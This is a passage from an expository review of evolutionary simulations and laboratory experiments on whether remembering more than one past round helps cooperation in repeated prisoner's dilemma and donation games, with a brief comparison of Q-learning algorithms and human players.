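Most of the models so far assume that mutations are rare, which makes the calculations much easier. But Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, point out that people in experiments try new behaviour far too often for this assumption to hold. They simulated populations of up to 200 players in an endless donation game and varied the mutation rate u, the probability that a player revising their strategy picks a random one instead of considering someone else's.

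In a population of 100 with fairly strong selection (β = 10), cooperation first fell and then rose as mutation became rarer:

- At u = 1, strategies are random and players cooperate half of the time.
- At somewhat lower rates, selection favours defectors and cooperation falls towards zero.
- Around u = 0.1, cooperation jumps to nearly 100%, and it is highest near u = 0.01.
- By about u = 0.0001, it has fallen towards zero again.

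When mutation was rare, players cooperated little if b/c was below 2. With a mutation rate near 0.01, reactive-1 players cooperated at high rates even below that ratio. The best mutation rates for memory-1 players were slightly higher, between 0.03 and 0.05.

Tkadlec and colleagues explain the rise with three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, and a generous tit-for-tat that forgives 10% of defections. With b = 1 and c = 0.7, generous players earn more than defectors only once they make up about 26% of a population in which everyone else defects. If mutation is rare, the generous strategy has to spread from a single player to that share mostly by luck, whereas frequent mutation keeps adding generous players.

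Mutation also protects cooperation once it is established, because it keeps producing defectors, which counter the drift towards leniency. An unconditional cooperator loses ten times as much to each defector as a generous player does. At mutation rates between about 2.5% and 6%, the three-strategy population cooperated in roughly 90% of its moves. At rates below 0.4%, almost everyone defected almost all the time.

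A further test supports this account. Tkadlec and colleagues replaced always cooperate with a second copy of always defect, so the population no longer had a lenient strategy to drift towards. Cooperation was then high at all sufficiently low mutation rates.

Mutation was still necessary when strategies remembered two rounds instead of one. In simulations with deterministic memory-2 strategies, cooperation evolved readily when its cost was low, but at intermediate costs it evolved only at intermediate mutation rates. At high costs it hardly evolved.

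### Larger populations

Nowak extended this work to populations of up to 100,000. Earlier simulations had matched every player with every other, which is slow in large populations. He instead had each player choose one partner at random per generation, so most players' payoffs came from only a few games. Having each player choose 100 partners made almost no difference.

With 1,000 players, a mutation rate of 1% and β = 10, memory-1 players reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma tested, including games in which taking turns yields a higher payoff than steady cooperation. In the donation game, populations of 1,000 and 10,000 still cooperated at high rates when the cost was 99.7% of the benefit, but cooperation collapsed at 99.8%.

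At a cost of 99.7%, an all-or-none player would have to remember at least 333 rounds to deter defection. Nowak's players remembered one round, and their cooperation depended instead on a large population that kept producing new strategies. At a cost of 95% and β = 10, each period of defection lasted around 100,000 generations when mutation was rare, but only a few hundred when the mutation rate was about 0.5%.

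Among 1,000 players, moderate mutation made periods of cooperation about two and a half times as long as rare mutation did, but among 100 players it only shortened them. At this high cost of cooperation, mutation helped the smaller population by ending defection sooner, not by protecting cooperation. The protective effect that Tkadlec and colleagues describe may therefore need a larger population when the benefit of cooperation barely exceeds its cost.

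Three other conditions matter for Nowak's result:

- **Selection must be neither too weak nor too strong.** At a cost of 95%, cooperation was low at β = 1 or below. At β = 10,000, a population of 100 almost never cooperated, and larger ones did so only in a narrow range of mutation rates.
- **Mistakes must be rare.** Every response in the main simulations had at least a 0.01% chance of being C and the same chance of being D, which acts like a small error rate. When Nowak raised this to about 1%, players lost efficiency in some games, especially prisoner's dilemmas.
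- **New strategies must often be extreme.** Each new response had a one-third chance of being almost certain cooperation, a one-third chance of being almost certain defection, and otherwise fell anywhere in between. When he drew responses evenly from the whole range, the population solved few games.

Mistakes reduce cooperation much more when c is close to b, because reactive-1 players can then forgive very little before defection becomes profitable. If they forgive up to that limit, two of them cooperate at a rate of 1 − ε/(1 − c/b), where ε is the error rate. With c/b = 0.997, this is 97% at an error rate of 0.01% but only 67% at 0.1%. With c/b = 0.5, it is still 98% at an error rate of 1%.

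How new strategies arise matters in other models too. Models usually assume that every strategy is equally likely to appear next. When García and Traulsen (2012) replaced this assumption with plausible alternatives in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, cooperation declined, whereas Nowak's choice raises it. I find it reasonable that people try clear-cut rules more often than finely balanced ones, but neither set of simulations can establish that.

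### Where a second round still helps

When Nowak allowed only near-certain cooperation or near-certain defection as responses, memory-1 players did not reach the maximum payoff in any prisoner's dilemma, while memory-2 players reached it in every game.

The earlier results explain the failure in donation games. A player limited to extreme responses can't use generous tit-for-tat, which requires forgiving with a small probability. Win-stay lose-shift is then the only memory-1 rule that can keep cooperation stable despite mistakes, and it can do so only when b/c is at least 2. No donation game in Nowak's main set has b/c above 2.

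The success of the restricted memory-2 players is harder to explain. Among the deterministic memory-2 strategies that Hilbe and colleagues tested with mistakes, none could sustain cooperation as a strict equilibrium when b/c was below about 1.5. Yet Nowak's set includes donation games with b/c as low as 1.125. Frequent mutation must be helping here as well, probably by maintaining a mixture of strategies that is more stable than any one of them alone. The equilibrium threshold describes a population in which everyone uses the same strategy, so it can overstate the b/c that a mixed population needs to sustain cooperation.

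Memory-2 also helped in snowdrift games, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. In most of these games, a pair earns the most by taking turns. They can swap roles every round, or keep the same roles for a long time before swapping.

Against random memory-1 opponents, players who hold their roles earn more than players who swap, so a random population moves towards holding. In most of the games affected, less efficient versions of holding then replace the efficient one, and swapping strategies can't invade. When Nowak started the population with swapping strategies, the population kept the maximum payoff in every game. So one round of memory is enough to sustain the best outcome, but the population doesn't reach it from a random start. With two rounds of memory, many ways of taking turns are stable, and the population always reached one.

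### Why the conclusions differ

The models disagree less about what memory does than about what else they allow to vary.

| Model | Players | Selection | Mutation | Strategies | Game length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Any number | Weak | Rare | Reactive-n and memory-n | Endless, and δ varied for n = 1 to 3 |
| Stewart and Plotkin | 10 when memory evolves | Strong | Rare | Counts over m rounds | Endless |
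| Glynatsi and colleagues | 100 | Moderate | Rare | Mainly reactive-1 to reactive-3 | Endless |
| Tkadlec and colleagues | Up to 200 | Fairly strong | Varied | Reactive-1, memory-1, deterministic memory-2 | Endless |
| Nowak | 100 to 100,000 | Varied | Varied | Memory-1 and memory-2 | Endless, plus δ = 0.999 for memory-1 |

When mutation is rare, a strategy that can invade a population of defectors takes a long time to appear. Longer memory shortens this time by making stable defecting strategies scarce, and frequent mutation shortens it by supplying more potential invaders. Long memory can therefore make up for unfavourable evolutionary conditions, such as rare mutation, but cooperation does not require it.

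This fits the evidence, but the simulations don't test it well. In Nowak's large populations, memory-1 players already do about as well as possible in prisoner's dilemmas, leaving no room for a second remembered round to help. His populations of 100 did have room for improvement, but memory-2 players did only about as well as memory-1 players, except in snowdrift games. This is weak evidence against longer memory, because most of the donation games in his main set have b/c below 1.5, where an all-or-none strategy needs more than two rounds of memory. Hilbe and colleagues found that a second round helped most when b/c was between 1.5 and 2.

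Of the models in the table, only Sun and colleagues' varies both the continuation probability and memory length. Most of the other models of longer memory use long-term payoffs, including the one in Murase and Baek's *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023). Li and Kendall's theorems are meant to cover games that may end, but they don't show how the value of memory changes with δ. Kretz varied both memory and the number of rounds, but in tournaments that eliminated strategies and never introduced new ones.

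Nowak tested a game with a 0.001 chance of ending after each round, which lasts 1,000 rounds on average, and got essentially the same results as in the endless game. Because the test covered only memory-1 strategies in long games, it doesn't show what happens in games of five or ten rounds, or whether longer memory would help there.

A large population with frequent mutation also cannot make up for a short game. Full cooperation can be an equilibrium only if δ is at least c/b, whatever the players remember. When the cost c is 99.7% of the benefit b, this requires at least 333 expected rounds, so Nowak's most striking result depends on very long interactions even though his players remember only one round.

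## Do people remember more than one round, and does it depend on how long the game lasts?

In laboratory games without mistakes, most people choose strategies that depend only on the last round, but more of them look further back when games last longer. This fits the prediction that extra memory helps more in long games, although the numbers are small and people don't use the extra memory as the models predict. Mistakes seem to matter at least as much as the length of the game. When experimenters reversed some moves at random, most people appeared to base their choices on more than one round.

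### What people choose at different game lengths

Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *Strategy Choice in The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, varied δ and recorded how many past rounds people's strategies used. In the first phase of each session, people chose every move themselves. In the second, they also wrote down a plan, which they could revise between games, but they still made their own moves. In the third, the plan determined their moves for around 15 games. People earned real money from these games, so they had a reason to choose the plan carefully.

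In some sessions, a plan could contain only an opening move and a response to each outcome of the last round. In others, people could also choose from a menu that included longer-memory strategies, such as defecting only after X defections in a row or punishing for X rounds. Each player earned 25 points for mutual defection and either 32 or 48 for mutual cooperation. A lone defector earned 50 and a lone cooperator 12.

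The table shows the final plans of the 162 people who had the menu.

| δ | Expected rounds | Reward for mutual cooperation | People | Plans that used more than the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 48 | 34 | 1 (3%) |
| 0.75 | 4 | 32 | 28 | 1 (4%) |
| 0.75 | 4 | 48 | 30 | 4 (13%) |
| 0.9 | 10 | 32 | 34 | 5 (15%) |
| 0.95 | 20 | 32 | 36 | 9 (25%) |

At both reward levels, the share of longer-memory plans rises with δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette tested only the last increase, from δ = 0.9 to 0.95, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Fisher's exact test on the counts in the table gives p ≈ 0.03 for the difference between δ = 0.75 and δ = 0.95 at the lower reward. But this test treats people as independent, although they played against others in the same session and there were only two sessions at each δ. People in the longer games also had less practice. At δ = 0.95 they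 had played only 9 to 11 games when they settled on a final plan, compared with 31 to 37 at δ = 0.75 with the same reward.

All nine longer-memory plans at δ = 0.95 were patient. Five people chose a version of grim that gives up on cooperation only after two bad rounds in a row, two chose a version that waits for three, and the other two chose tit-for-two-tats and tit-for-three-tats. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that people are less willing to start a long punishment when they expect many more rounds. All nine plans leave isolated defections unpunished, so they use memory differently from the strategies that stabilise cooperation in the models.

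People chose longer memory more often as δ rose, which directly tests part of the theory. These results can't show whether longer memory raises cooperation, because people chose their own memory length and a higher δ encourages cooperation anyway. In the menu sessions, cooperation rose from 42% at δ = 0.9 to 56% at δ = 0.95, an increase far too large for a few extra patient plans to explain.

### When people can write any rule

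A menu may steer people towards the strategies on it. In *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Romero and Rosokha (2017) let people build strategies of any length from "if this, then that" rules, such as "if we both cooperated in the last two rounds, then defect". If several rules matched the recent history, the longest one determined the move. The games had δ = 0.95 and the same payoffs as Dal Bó and Fréchette's games with the lower reward. The analysis covers only the 82 of 116 Purdue University students who passed a quiz about the interface.

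At some point in this experiment, 65 of the 82 people used a rule based on three or more past rounds, and only four never considered more than one. But about three quarters of all choices came from rules based on at most one round. When Romero and Rosokha grouped the complete strategies by how they behaved against a wide range of opponents, about 75% fell into four groups centred on one-round strategies: tit-for-tat, grim, always defect, and a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection.

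This explains most of the apparent conflict with the 25% in the previous experiment. Dal Bó and Fréchette classified each person's final plan as a whole, whereas the count of 65 includes anyone who used a long rule even once. A long rule may also change very little, since someone could play tit-for-tat after almost every history and have a special response to one rare sequence of moves.

Some of these special responses did matter. Forty of the 82 people at some point had a rule to defect after two or more rounds of mutual cooperation. Romero and Rosokha suggest that people use such a rule to check whether they can exploit the other player, which is more useful when many rounds remain. Defecting against a grim player ends cooperation for good.

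To measure the effect, the researchers simulated games between every pair of participants' final strategies. Then they deleted every rule longer than one round and ran the games again.

| | All rules | One-round rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first four rounds | 69% | 69% |
| Cooperation in the last four rounds | 54% | 66% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 59% | 67% |

Longer memory therefore lowered cooperation in this group, the opposite of what Sun and colleagues found for evolving populations. The difference is clear in the last four rounds (p = 0.01) but weaker over the whole game (p = 0.10). The two results are compatible because successful strategies have time to spread in the evolutionary models, while this simulation deleted rules without letting anyone adapt. People also seem to have still been learning, since cooperation rose from 56% to 76% when one group took back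 control of their moves after the automatic games.

The most successful strategy in the experiment did use a second round of memory, and it resembles the strategy for 20-round games described earlier. It forgave a defection in the first round, which let it cooperate with people who opened with a defection and then played tit-for-tat. It punished any later defection at once, so defectors could not exploit its forgiveness again.

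### How much can moves alone reveal?

Most experiments record only moves, so researchers have to infer the strategies behind them. The usual method starts with a list of candidate strategies and assumes that each person follows one of them throughout, making the prescribed move with probability β and the opposite move otherwise. If a strategy predicts C of a person's moves correctly and E incorrectly, that person's record has probability β^C(1−β)^E under that strategy. The method then finds the value of β and the share of people using each strategy that make everyone's moves most likely. At β = 0.95, each wrong prediction in place of a correct one makes a person's record 19 times less likely under that strategy.

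The method can detect longer memory only if the list includes longer-memory strategies and the games last long enough to distinguish them from shorter-memory ones. For example, tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats make the same moves until someone defects.

Dal Bó and Fréchette applied the method to their own data with eleven candidate strategies, six of which use more than one round of memory. They estimated the share of longer-memory players at 0% with the lower reward and 7% with the higher reward when δ = 0.5, 3% and 18% respectively when δ = 0.75, and 21% when δ = 0.9. These shares rise with δ, much as they do in the chosen plans.

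They also checked whether their method could be missing longer memory by simulating 6,000 experiments of the same size as their own, in which 60–67% of players used longer-memory strategies. No simulation produced an estimate as low as the one from the real data. At δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the two values they simulated, this rules out a large majority of longer-memory players, but a modest minority could have gone undetected.

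Longer memory is harder to detect in short games. Even in the simulated populations, always defect, grim or tit-for-tat could explain all of a player's moves in about two thirds of games with more than one round at δ = 0.5, compared with about one third at δ = 0.9. For real people, the figures were 92% and 75%. Part of any increase in estimated memory with δ could therefore come from better detection, so the plans that people wrote down are stronger evidence.

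The method can also miss rules that people rarely use. In another simulation, Romero and Rosokha gave players a rule to defect after three rounds of mutual cooperation. As the share of players with this rule rose from 0% to 100%, cooperation fell from 51% to 35%, but the estimated shares of the familiar strategies hardly changed. The method counted the extra defections as slips, which lowered β from 0.95 to 0.91.

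### Longer memory or chance?

The opposite error is possible too. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, point out that a person who remembers one round and sometimes chooses at random can produce moves that look like two or three rounds of memory. They reanalysed nearly 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments with 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. In the second half of sessions, people cooperated at these average rates:

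| Last round (own move first) | Cooperation in the next round |
|---|---|
| CC | 97% |
| CD | 33% |
| DC | 38% |
| DD | 4% |

Suppose someone who follows these averages opens with cooperation against a player who always defects. They cooperate again with probability 0.33 and then defect with probability 0.67, so in about 22% of such games their first three moves match those of tit-for-two-tats. Conversely, someone who really plays tit-for-two-tats sometimes cooperates after CD and sometimes doesn't, which looks random in a one-round analysis.

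Backhaus and Breitmoser conclude that a model with three types of people fits the data best. One type nearly always defects. The other two differ in how often they cooperate in the first round, but then both respond to the previous round roughly as in the table, choosing at random after CD and DC. As δ rises, the defecting type becomes less common and the most cooperative type more common, while the responses to the previous round hardly change. Longer games thus seem to make people more willing to try cooperation without much changing how they react to each other.

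This analysis starts from one-round strategies, so it isn't designed to measure how memory length changes with δ. Backhaus and Breitmoser report that a check with two-round strategies supports their starting point. Heller and Tubul's *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) covers the same collection of experiments, using a machine-learning method that groups people by how often they cooperated in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Heller and Tubul found five groups, each close to a familiar deterministic strategy, so they disagree with Backhaus and Breitmoser about how much people randomise. When they allowed for longer histories, the round before last had a systematic but relatively small effect.

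This collection is large, but it contains little information about each person. Fewer than a quarter of the more than 1,900 people faced the outcome CD at least five times in the second half of their session. With two rounds of memory, there are even fewer observations of each record per person. A small average effect of the second round could mean that everyone gives it a little weight or that a few people rely on it heavily.

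*Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023) helps to separate the two explanations by letting people set a probability of cooperating after each outcome, again with δ = 0.95. In the main sessions, which allowed only one round of memory, most strategies included some randomness, although people moved towards deterministic ones with experience. In further sessions without the memory limit, people replaced some of the random one-round strategies with deterministic strategies that used more than one round of memory. Some behaviour that looks random in a one-round analysis may therefore be a response to earlier rounds.

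Backhaus and Breitmoser argue that people who must commit to a plan for many games may prefer a simple one, because its results are easier to predict, and may accept more risk, because gains and losses average out. If so, studies that ask people to write down their plans could understate how much memory people use when they choose move by move.

### Games in which moves go wrong

The strongest evidence that people look back more than one round comes from games with mistakes. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, had 384 people play donation games at Harvard with δ = 7/8, or eight expected rounds. In the main sessions, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players knew when it had changed their own move but saw only the other player's final move, not the intended one, so they couldn't tell an accident from a deliberate defection. Other sessions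 used an error rate of 1/16 or no errors.

Using the estimation method described above, Fudenberg and colleagues found that 65% of people used more than one round of memory when there were errors, compared with 28% when there were none. When there were errors and cooperation could be an equilibrium, people cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds immediately after their partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before responding, unlike the all-or-none strategies, which punish the first mismatch. Few people used tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift.

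The gap between 65% and 28% doesn't isolate the effect of errors, because the error-free group combines 48 people from this experiment with people from earlier ones, some of which had δ = 0.5 or 0.75. At δ = 0.5, seven out of eight games end within three rounds, compared with one in three at δ = 7/8. Fudenberg and colleagues chose δ = 7/8 because very short games make it hard to see how far back people look. They also note that errors produce a wider variety of histories, which makes strategies easier to tell apart.

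But better detection can't explain the whole gap. The longer-memory populations in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 6,000 simulations used the mix of strategies that Fudenberg and colleagues had estimated. The method detected that mix even in games where the only mistakes were the players' own slips, and real players in those games looked clearly different from the simulated ones. So people seem to use more memory when a single defection may be an accident, but we can't tell how much of the difference comes from errors and how much from longer games.

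### Is forgetting the reason?

Dal Bó and Fréchette have some evidence that forgetting isn't why people use only the last round. In most of their sessions, players saw the result of each round as it happened and the full history only between games. In two further sessions at δ = 0.9, with 38 people, all earlier moves and payoffs in the current game stayed on the screen while people chose. The interface also let them write separate responses to each two-round record. Even so, 84% of final plans used at most the last round, compared with 85% in the menu sessions. Six people chose the two-round format, and four used it to write a strategy consistent with tit-for-tat.

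So at this game length, people seem to ignore the older rounds rather than forget them. Participants in Romero and Rosokha's experiments could also see the history of play, so their long rules show what people are willing to use, not what they can remember unaided. Recall could still limit people in everyday life, where they may have to keep track of many partners over months or years. In these experiments, each person deals with one partner at a time, often quickly (an average of 1.3 seconds per decision in Fudenberg and colleagues' games).

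*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Q-learning, a method in which a program learns the long-run value of each move by trial and error. The comparison covered four values of δ from 0.5 to 0.95 and three rewards for mutual cooperation. With standard settings, the algorithms cooperated less than people in all twelve combinations, and never cooperated when δ and the reward were both low. Algorithms that experimented more cooperated more than people when δ and the reward were both very high. But the study varied memory length only for the algorithms, where the programmer sets it, so it can't show whether people gain more from longer memory as games get longer.
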